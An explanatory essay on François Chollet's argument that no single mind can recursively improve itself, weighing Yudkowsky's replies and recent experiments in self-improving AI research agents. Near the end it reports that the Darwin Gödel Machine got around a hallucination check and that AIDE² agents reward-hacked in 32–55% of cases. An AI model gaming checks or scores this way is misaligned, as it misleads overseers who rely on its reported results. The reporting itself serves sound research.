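# Chollet's argument that no single mind can recursively improve itself

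## What Chollet claimed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design ever better machines and soon far surpass humans. The mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever (quoted in full in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought it beyond question that human intelligence would then fall far behind.

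Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later made the idea more specific. He calls a first AI able to start such a process a "seed AI", a term he says he coined in 1998. It would do this through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a 2008 post that describes recursion as what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms.

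François Chollet rejected the whole idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, and worked at Google at the time. In 2019 he introduced the first of the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

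### The argument in steps

Chollet's target is a story in which a seed AI, slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, starts designing better AIs and overtakes human intelligence by orders of magnitude in a short time. His case against it goes roughly like this:

1. No human brain, working alone, has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. Chollet calls this "a purely empirical statement", in a passage that Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* reproduces.
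2. Billions of human brains have come and gone. If one brain could do it within one lifetime, so many trials would have produced a case by now. A single human brain therefore cannot do it.
3. Together, those billions of brains have accumulated knowledge and tools over thousands of years. The result is civilisation, which may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human. The work takes countless people, and Chollet expects it to happen "over centuries".
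4. A superhuman AI would then be in the position that each of us is in now. It could develop an AI greater than itself "no more than any of us can".
5. It would instead become one more contributor to civilisation, which would use it to build the next AIs. Improvement would carry on at about the pace it already has.

The inference from step 3 to step 4 is the difficult one. Chollet's observations up to that point are all about human brains, but step 4 is about a machine that nobody has built yet, which may differ from a brain in speed, size and access to its own workings. Yudkowsky criticizes this inference in most of his reply. No number of human failures can establish that such a machine would also fail, so Chollet needs a reason to think that the limit applies to minds in general. He bases that reason on a theory of what intelligence is.

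### Three claims and how they depend on each other

Chollet's essay makes three claims without distinguishing them. The *single-mind claim* is that one mind working alone cannot design a mind greater than itself. The *collective claim* is that only a civilisation, with its tools and accumulated knowledge, produces greater intelligence. The *pace claim* is that this collective improvement is roughly linear, adding a similar amount in each period, and will remain so when AI contributes to it.

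Chollet derives the collective claim from the single-mind claim. If no mind can create greater intelligence alone, and greater intelligence is going to appear anyway, then many minds must create it together. The pace claim does not follow from either, because a civilisation could improve its AI collectively and still do so faster every year. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) took roughly this position in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but disagreed with Chollet about pace, because scientists use scientific progress to make further progress.

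The pace claim depends on the single-mind claim in one place. Chollet infers from past progress that AI will not change the rate of progress, but the past is a fair guide only if no single AI can run the whole loop of improvement by itself, at machine speed. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same objection in the MIRI reply, where he says Chollet assumes that an AI can contribute only a little to better AI and then concludes that the improvement will be spread across civilisation.

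The single-mind claim, if true, means only that a lone seed AI cannot cause an intelligence explosion. A large population of machines could still cause one, and Yudkowsky says it matters little whether one pictures a hundred agents or a single agent, provided the whole behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way. Chollet has to establish the pace claim to rule out any explosion at all.

### Intelligence outside the brain

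In Chollet's view, people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone. He thinks it arises from a brain, a body, an environment and a culture acting together. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body might never learn to use it, or even survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, so most of that person's potential went unused.

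He makes a similar argument about exceptional people. In passages quoted by Mind Matters, he writes that IQ predicts success up to a point, but that he sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet argues that if the brain were what held people back, the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more should be solving problems that no one else can. Two reported test scores are weak evidence for this. The comparison also covers only the narrow range of human brains, so it can show at most that small differences between brains matter less than one might think.

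Chollet argues that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, language, institutions and other people. Someone who takes notes or writes a program is moving part of their thinking into the world. He says the ability to design AI also lies mainly in collective tools, and that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck". A bottleneck is the part of a system that limits the whole once the other parts have improved. Speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not raise output if the machines along it cannot keep up, and in Chollet's view a better brain would similarly be limited by its surroundings.

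Chollet does not deny that feedback loops exist. He lists several: better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, larger empires can afford larger armies, and money earns more money. What he denies is that such loops compound without limit. Steady compounding would mean

X(t + 1) = a · X(t), with a fixed a greater than 1,

so that after t rounds X has grown by a factor of a to the power t. No complex real-world system behaves like that, he writes. Linear progress would be X(t + 1) = X(t) + c, with the same amount c added each round. This is equivalent to a multiplier of 1 + c/X(t), which sinks towards 1 as X grows. Bottlenecks are what is supposed to drag the multiplier down.

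This is too strong as a universal rule. Yudkowsky points to world economic output, which has grown exponentially even though many of its inputs could have run short. He adds that a feedback loop's speed matters as well as its existence, since the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also a positive feedback loop. Neither objection refutes the weaker version, that improving one part of a system often exposes a limit in another. But that version leaves open how soon the limit takes effect and how far the system has improved by then.

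### The "no free lunch" theorem

Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving algorithm does better than random chance across all possible problems, because whatever it gains on some it loses on others. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. He argues that octopuses and humans are each good at the problem of being what they are, and that nobody can make either arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain.

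Yudkowsky's answer is that our world is not a random sample of all possible problems. Suppose a coin has come up heads a thousand times running. Someone who treats every possible sequence of heads and tails as equally likely must still put the next toss at 50-50, and nobody can beat that forecast on average over all sequences. Nearly all of those sequences are patternless, though, and the world we live in is full of patterns. A simple formula known as Laplace's rule of succession exploits this. After M heads and N tails it puts the probability of another head at

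(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about two-thirds that the next toss is heads. The rule does not depend on knowing beforehand which way the coin is biased and can estimate any fixed bias from the tosses, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general still, and will notice when heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot detect. So methods can differ in generality in any world with some order, and the theorem does not show that humans are the most general.

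This seems right, and the theorem gives Chollet's argument little support. His observation that every intelligent system we know of is specialised to some degree does not depend on it. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem, but he doesn't think it follows that the learner needs so much experience that progress must be slow.

### How he has put it since

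Chollet repeated the argument in 2019 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *François Chollet*. He said that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but that it typically does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation. He asked Fridman to imagine a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to accelerate even more. Air resistance would cap its speed, and without air some other limit would, perhaps the speed of light.

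His main example in the interview was science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI. Science produces technology, and technology such as computers and the internet speeds up science. But he argued that science uses exponentially more people and equipment while its output stays linear. Researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, they spend more effort keeping up with one another, and the cheap experiments have already been run. He called this "exponential friction". He also suggested that investment in science adjusts to keep progress linear, because the community expects linear progress. This second explanation is in tension with the first, because if the steady pace partly reflects how much people choose to invest, a sudden supply of cheap artificial researchers might change it.

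Chollet was more modest in the interview than the essay's title suggests. He conceded that something like an explosion is probably possible "to some extent" within a specific area. He called his use of science as a model an intuition and said he was only trying to question a dominant narrative, not to prove anything.

More recently Chollet has been trying to build self-improving systems himself. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a talk in which he described his laboratory Ndea's plan for a program that would solve new problems by assembling reusable pieces of code. It would improve with experience by adding the new pieces it discovers to a library. He hopes that such systems will accelerate science. In Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a March 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, he predicts artificial general intelligence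 by 2030. The summary also says that the core program might be fewer than 10,000 lines long and work on a large base of knowledge, and that the aim is for it to keep improving without human involvement.

If the summary is accurate, that sounds much like a seed AI. This isn't necessarily a retraction, because a system can improve itself without human help and still slow down as it meets bottlenecks, which is what he told Fridman. The "centuries" of collective work in the 2017 essay could also include the centuries of science already done. But the single-mind claim is harder to reconcile with a small program that improves itself without human help.

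The closest thing to a recent restatement of the argument is a social-media post by Chollet, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where there is little left to gain past a certain point. He thinks humans are already close to that point and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

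Unlike the bottleneck argument, this one puts a ceiling on intelligence itself. The ceiling applies to efficiency, however, so a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person but thought a thousand times faster could still get far more done. Towell doubts that tools make up the difference. A notebook can store 500 variables, but it does not let its owner consider them all at once.

### What counts as one mind, as designing and as greater

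Chollet told Fridman that there is "no hard delimitation of what makes an intelligent agent". That view is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what counts as a single mind. None of the billions of brains in his count worked entirely alone, since nearly all had language, teachers and tools. The same problem arises with machines. A company might run ten thousand copies of one model that read the scientific literature, pass results to each other and together build a better model. The single-mind claim is false if those copies count as one mind, and if they count as a civilisation it survives but no longer rules out much that anyone was worried about. Salvaggio similarly asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is.

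"Designing" is vague too. Engineers who train a neural network write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. It is unclear whether the engineers have designed the result. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and became far better than any human player. If training counts as designing, people working in teams have already designed things that outdo them, at least at single tasks. If it doesn't, an AI could train a superior successor without designing anything in Chollet's sense. It is also unclear whether the designer must start from nothing. Humans had no blueprint of a mind to work from, but an AI might start with its own code and change one part of it.

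"Greater" is the hardest of the three for Chollet to define, because he rejects a single scale of intelligence. He told Fridman that intelligence is "very multidimensional", and in the essay he ties it to particular problems. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject linear models of intelligence, and expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. A model might then build a successor that programs better than it does but reasons worse about physical objects, and it would be unclear whether the successor was greater. Chollet could avoid this difficulty by naming the ability he has in mind. The obvious candidate is skill at designing AI, since an intelligence explosion would depend on it.

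## What human history can show about other minds

Chollet infers that no artificial mind will recursively improve itself from the fact that no human mind has. How far to trust this inference depends on how many past cases there are and how closely the new case resembles them. Chollet counts billions of human lives as cases, which makes the argument sound strong, but an AI may not resemble any of them.

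### Who counts as a trial

Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used against the "no free lunch" argument, also gives a way to put numbers on this inference. After n failures and no successes, it sets the chance of success on the next try at

1 / (n + 2).

The rule follows from two assumptions set out in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. One is that every try has the same unknown chance of success. The other is that, before the first try, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

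The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever lived. If we round that down to 100 billion and count each person as one failed attempt to design a greater mind, the chance that the next person succeeds is about 1 in 100 billion, which is close enough to zero to match Chollet's "cannot".

But hardly any of those people tried. Life expectancy at birth averaged about 10 years for most of history, so many died as children, and PRB estimates that about 108 billion people were born before 1950, when almost nobody had access to a computer. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count only once the event has become much more likely than before. One of its examples is the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, which could not have collapsed before it existed. By that standard,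 a medieval farmer should not be counted as someone who tried and failed to design an AI. If, for illustration, 10,000 people have seriously tried, the next person's chance is about 1 in 10,000, ten million times higher than the earlier estimate.

There have been no trials for a new kind of mind, and with n = 0 Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2. That figure comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption, so nobody should use it as a forecast. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the same calculation would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950 at 50%.

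Even for humans the rule doesn't support "cannot". After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is

m / (n + m + 1).

If we count the 109 billion people who have died as failures and the 8 billion now living as tries still under way, the chance that at least one living person succeeds alone is 8/117, or about 7%. This estimate isn't credible, since it gives a newborn the same chance as a computer scientist. But the calculation does show that a very long run of failures is weaker evidence that nobody will succeed when a very large number of tries is still to come.

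One repair is to add a number M to the bottom of the fraction, making it 1/(n + M + 2), and to choose M so that the chance of success on the first try is sensible. Someone who thinks a first attempt at such a hard problem has a one-in-a-million chance would set M at about a million. The 10,000 human failures then barely change the estimate, and for an AI, with no failures to count, the estimate is just the forecaster's starting belief. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which applies rules of this kind to forecasts of human-level AI, lists both the first-trial probability and the definition of a trial among the inputs a forecaster has to supply. The forecaster also has to choose whether an AI continues the human series or begins a new one. Chollet's conclusion depends on that choice, which the number of human failures can't justify.

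### Problems that nobody has solved yet

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the same reasoning would rule out solving any problem that is still unsolved. By 1900, about 104.5 billion people had lived, on the Population Reference Bureau's figures, and none had discovered the theory of relativity, but Albert Einstein published the first part of it in 1905.

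Chollet denies only that one mind will build superhuman AI alone, which is a narrower claim than this objection assumes. He also discussed Einstein on the Lex Fridman Podcast, describing him as "a genius with a big problem at the right time". Einstein might have remained a patent clerk, he said, if he hadn't come across such a problem when he did.

Chollet's view that discoveries depend on timing is sensible, but it undermines the evidence he draws from the billions of people who never built a mind smarter than their own. If timing matters so much, most of them had no fair chance, because the mathematics, the computers and the problem itself did not yet exist. A capable mind that arrived once these were in place might succeed where earlier ones failed.

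### How little humans differ

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the sample, in the MIRI reply, is that human brains, including those of geniuses, are nearly all alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky also gives a genetic reason why no human is likely to have a complex mental faculty that everyone else lacks. If such a faculty needed ten separate parts, and half the population carried the gene for each, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would inherit all ten. Natural selection only weakly favors a benefit that appears so rarely, so complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species have to be nearly universal.

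This seems right, and it means that the 117 billion lives are much less varied evidence than one might expect from their number. It leaves open whether minds built differently would be much better at designing minds. Chollet could answer that few possible designs beat the brain by much, and that any that did would still have to wait for the same slow experiments. His later view that human learning is already close to an efficiency limit is an answer of that sort, but it is a claim about minds in general and needs its own evidence.

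### Chimpanzees and culture

Yudkowsky argues that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon. By his figure, humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet the practical difference between the two species is enormous. Anyone who had studied only chimpanzees and taken the cleverest as the limit for all minds would have been badly wrong.

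The best answer on Chollet's side is that culture may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans 10,000 years ago had brains much like ours and built no rockets. In a passage quoted in the MIRI reply, Chollet writes that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". On this view, the Moon landing came from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and the comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that progress is collective.

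Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees have not built up anything comparable, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home still doesn't learn algebra. Something in the human brain made accumulated culture possible. Yudkowsky is also unconvinced by Chollet's example of children who grow up without human contact. The visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Human brains evolved with both light and other people present, so their development could come to depend on both. The damage that isolation does to a child is therefore a poor measure of how much intelligence comes from outside the brain.

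An AI could also start by absorbing much of human culture through reading. Chollet would presumably say that this only brings the AI to the level of a well-read human. The chimpanzee comparison can't settle that dispute, since brains and culture changed together, but it does refute any general rule that the best performers of one species set the limit for others.

### What AlphaGo Zero did

Yudkowsky's other counterexample is a Go program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero*. The program started with only the rules of Go and an untrained neural network, and played against itself. Before each move, it combined the network with a search through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves this process produced and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, which produced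 better games to learn from, and so on.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days of training, it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

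Yudkowsky thinks Chollet's argument needs roughly the premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation already has. People had studied Go for thousands of years, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days, so the premise is false as a general rule. Chollet would have to explain why it still holds for designing AI.

There are decent explanations for AlphaGo Zero's success. DeepMind's announcement credits 17 people with the work, so the achievement was first of all a team's. The program improved its play, but its designers had fixed the method by which it learned, and Yudkowsky says that nothing he would call a seed AI, meaning an AI built to improve its own design, was involved. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play 4.9 million practice games in three days, entirely on a computer. Quanta Magazine notes that the method mainly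 suits problems with a vast number of possibilities and a best one to find. Nobody can test designs for a greater mind that quickly, and it isn't obvious how to score them.

Chollet can also point to his concession to Fridman that gains within a specific area can be fast, but how much he concedes depends on how narrow that area has to be. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a single architecture. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that play can be both general and strong. All three are board games, but parts of AI research also have a clear score, such as how fast a training program runs, so his concession may cover more than he intended.

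### One chess player against thousands

In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information between them. If so, a machine would not need the processing power of a thousand brains to outdo a thousand people.

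Later games make this look less decisive. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played more than 143,000 people in a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The game lasted six and a half weeks and ended in a draw (Michigan Public, 2025). *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports that the crowd forced the draw by repeating the position in a queen endgame, and quotes Carlsen calling its play "very, very sound chess". *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* (Paul) mentions three similar games. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, Carlsen beat a team drawn from all of Norway in 2014, and a crowd drew with Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11.

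The single player won three of the five games and drew the other two. This still supports a weaker form of Yudkowsky's point, since 143,000 people should do better than a draw if their abilities simply added together. But chess is a poor model of research, because a crowd has to agree on one move at a time, while scientists can divide a problem, specialise and build on each other's published results. Kasparov and Carlsen had also learned from generations of earlier players, so neither was really a lone mind.

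The argument that minds combine badly is also slightly awkward for someone who expects an intelligence explosion. If it holds for minds in general, a company's ten thousand copies of one AI might combine badly too. Yudkowsky would answer that machines can exchange information much faster than people can talk. That is plausible, but crowds of people playing chess provide no evidence either way.

### High IQ and achievement

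Chollet compares people with IQs of 130 and 170 to argue that better brains do not bring proportionally greater achievements. One participant in the LessWrong discussion defends him by asking how many of the millions of people with IQs above 150 have won a Nobel Prize or a similar award.

Very few people with very high IQs have won a top scientific prize, but that would be true however much IQ mattered. If 3 million people had such an IQ and 1,000 living people held a top scientific prize, only one in 3,000 of the high-IQ group would have a prize, even if every prizewinner came from that group. A better test would compare the group's success rate with everyone else's, and Chollet's examples of Feynman and Watson don't provide that comparison. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered Chollet by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, but picking famous successes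 has the same weakness as picking famous people with modest test scores.

Boaz Barak, who shares Chollet's doubts about individual genius, mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he adds that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. IQ scores provide almost no evidence about that possibility, because people with high scores are neither more numerous nor thousands of times faster than other people.

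Yudkowsky argues that the achievements of John von Neumann, a mathematician with an ordinary-sized brain, don't tell us whether a mind with a brain 100 times the size of his, running a million times faster, could do extraordinary things. Even if it could, von Neumann himself might have been no more impressive than he was, so we would expect to see the same von Neumann either way.

Yudkowsky also tests Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for computers to run their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. He has no measurements to support this number, and the true factor could be far lower. But even a fivefold gain would be hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim.

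### Ted Chiang's version

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in a New Yorker essay of 31 March 2021, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang is arguing against the fear that programs will design ever better versions of themselves without end. Chiang holds that recursive self-improvement does occur, but in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals, which is very close to Chollet's claim about collective improvement.

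*Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, accepts most of his argument, including the view that people build on what earlier generations left them. But it rejects one assumption, replying that "there is more than one way to Rome". That seems fair, since human experience shows that civilisation is one route to greater abilities but can't show that it is the only one. Chiang's point works better against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would automatically know how to make itself more intelligent. People are intelligent, and none of them has worked out how to do that to their own brain.

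### What the human record does establish

History gives Chollet good support on one point. The people who built AI relied on an enormous amount of inherited mathematics, machinery and institutions, and nobody has come close to building it without them. Individual talent mattered mainly when people worked on the right problem and could draw on others' results. An AI that thought at human speed, had a human's memory and worked alone would be in much the same position, so Chollet's "no more than any of us can" is a reasonable default for it.

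The default gets weaker as the machine becomes less like a human researcher. No person has thought a thousand times faster than their colleagues, made ten thousand working copies of themselves in an afternoon, or directly edited one part of their own mind and tested the result, so evidence about minds that can do these things has to come from the machines.

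## Experiments with AI systems that improve AI

The usual reply to Chollet is that an AI, unlike a brain, can read, copy, test and edit itself. It could copy itself, change one part of the copy, test both versions the same way, keep the better one, and repeat this thousands of times.

Yudkowsky's 2017 MIRI reply contains only part of this argument. In it, he asks why an AI with a larger, faster brain and a direct, high-bandwidth connection to its own programmable hardware wouldn't get more done than human civilisation. He adds that every newborn human must learn from scratch, while a machine could copy what another machine knows. Both points are about speed and access to tools. The stronger idea, that an AI would redesign its own cognitive algorithms, is in his earlier writing, such as the 2008 post on recursion.

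Copying also has the drawback that copies share blind spots. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 30 coding agents from one family of models the same 55 software problems. There was at least one problem that none of the agents solved, and 23 that fewer than half solved.

### Why early attempts stalled

The idea of a self-improving program is as old as AI research, but attempts to build one produced poor results for decades. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses what sceptics call the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a learning machine could keep improving itself without limit. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest, but both stopped making progress after a promising start. Other programs either learned from experience within a predetermined area, or were general but had to be programmed with whatever they "learned".

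Hall distinguishes the ability to build an AI as capable as oneself from the ability to build a better one. If humans can build an AI as capable as a human, that AI could presumably build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that either could build something better. A chain of machines that each design their successor might never improve.

Hall nevertheless thinks unlimited self-improvement is possible, and his model for it is the scientific community. Every scientist has a limited memory and dies, yet science as a whole has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. Hall argues that if we can build a machine with human-level intelligence, we can build one that emulates the scientific community. This argument is compatible with much of Chollet's collective claim but undermines his conclusion, since a civilisation's worth of researchers might fit inside one machine. It is weaker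 against the pace claim, because simulated scientists would also have to keep up with one another's work and wait for experiments, and Hall gives no reason to think these delays would disappear.

### What a machine can change about itself

An AI agent can most easily edit its scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around the model. It can also change the model's weights, usually by producing new training data and running more training. A more ambitious system could alter the training method, or the improvement procedure, the rules by which it proposes, tests and selects changes.

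Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for systems that can modify their own learning algorithm in any way a computer can express, within a framework that keeps only the useful changes. Much of what people now call self-improvement doesn't meet that standard. An agent that thinks for longer, or tries more answers and picks the best, usually keeps nothing for next time. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish this extra computation from learning that leaves a lasting change in the system.

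An AI with access to its own weights can read all of them without understanding them. Programmers write scaffold code in named parts, each with a purpose. Schmidhuber views a network's weights as its program too, but nobody wrote that program. Training repeatedly adjusted billions of numbers to reduce errors. The effect of a weight of 0.37 depends on the many others it combines with, and changing it to 0.38 might slightly alter thousands of unrelated answers. Nothing marks which weights are responsible for an ability such as good research judgement.

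The machine's advantage over a brain is therefore easier trial and error. It can make a change, measure the effect and undo the change, even without an explanation for the effect.

### From proof to testing

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a more cautious design, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. But it makes a rewrite only after proving that

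expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it,

where utility is a number measuring how well the machine achieves its goal. As long as the proof's assumptions about the machine and its surroundings are true, the machine never makes a change that it should expect to regret.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs are generally impractical. A proof would have to cover all the later effects of a change, including its effect on the search for further changes, in a world that the machine can describe only roughly. Nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will make a language model a better programmer. Trying the prompt on 100 problems and counting the successes is much easier, so later systems test their changes instead.

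A test covers only the problems in it, and scores vary by luck. If each useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a system that tries 100 useless changes will accept about five of them, and the chance that it accepts none is only 0.6%. The choice of test also determines what counts as "greater".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with a process closer to natural selection. A coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system then tests the new version on two programming benchmarks, Polyglot and SWE-bench, the second of which consists of real problems reported in open-source software. The system stores successful versions in a branching archive, so a later rewrite can start from an older version.

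People chose both tests. The underlying model's weights stay frozen, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process also stay the same. The baseline is the agent the system started with, so a higher score shows improvement over that agent, which may not have been close to the best that people could build.

The method assumes that an agent that is better at fixing other people's software will also be better at improving its own. This is plausible for small repairs, but less so for inventing a new kind of agent. The system also got around a check meant to catch hallucinations (things the model had made up), according to the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*.

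This is at most a modest counterexample to the claim that no single mind can recursively improve itself. A program can write a version of itself that programs better, which no person has done with their own brain. But the underlying model and the human-made definition of success stayed the same.

### Changing the weights

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a reason to expect that scaffold rewriting will eventually stall. If a system's quality starts at V₀ and can never exceed a ceiling B, the gains from all future rounds must satisfy

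gain₁ + gain₂ + gain₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If quality starts at 0.7 and cannot exceed 1, all future gains add up to at most 0.3, so they must shrink towards zero. A better scaffold can bring new solutions within reach, but the paper assumes that frozen weights set a final ceiling on what any scaffold can achieve. This is a small-scale version of Chollet's bottleneck argument. The assumption is still a hypothesis, and it does not specify how high the ceiling is. The paper describes an experiment that would test it, but the researchers did not run it.

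A system that updates its own weights might raise the limit on how far it can improve. In SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues built in 2025, a language model writes its own study material, and training on that material changes its weights. The model decides what to study, while people supply the training algorithm and the tasks that test whether the studying helped. This is more like a student making good notes than someone redesigning their brain, so SEAL is weak evidence against Chollet's claim about single minds. It does show that a model can help change its own weights without understanding them.

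Training a model on its own output can also make it more confident without making it more accurate. R-Zero generates its own problems and trains on its own answers, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 lists the declining quality of those answers among the method's known weaknesses.

AI models also train other models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given a fairly vague instruction and carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. This is useful work, but a larger model that trains a smaller one hasn't produced anything greater than itself.

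### Agents that do AI research

AIDE², a system built by Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, is the best test so far of whether an AI can improve an AI researcher. Its agents are programs that use a language model to improve code, such as the code that trains another model, and they measure their progress with a score.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of AI tasks until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent then attempts the same tasks on the same budget. Its grade is the average of its scores on data that it never saw:

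g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where r₁ is its score on the first task and T is the number of tasks. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all of them, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. The final agent also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, in 32% of cases, compared with 55%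 for the starting agent and 39% for the human-built one.

The improvements were fairly ordinary engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final agent switches between five strategies and regularly tries a new one on its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the whole history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One new rule, meant to guard against lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which of the other parts matter, even though all of them are in readable code.

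Weco chose the tasks and the rule for accepting rewrites, and these stayed fixed, as did both language models' weights. More importantly, the human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so although the research agents got better at research, they never took over the job of improving research agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that missing step separately by putting an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent, over three runs each. The self-improved agent averaged a final grade of 0.780, and the human-built one averaged 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. AIDE² therefore found better research agents without showing that improvement speeds up further improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement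 in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, across the whole field, some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

The main run is still some evidence against the single-mind claim. An agent that scored 0.749 wrote one that scored 0.778 on the same tasks, with no human help during the run. The tasks were samples of AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

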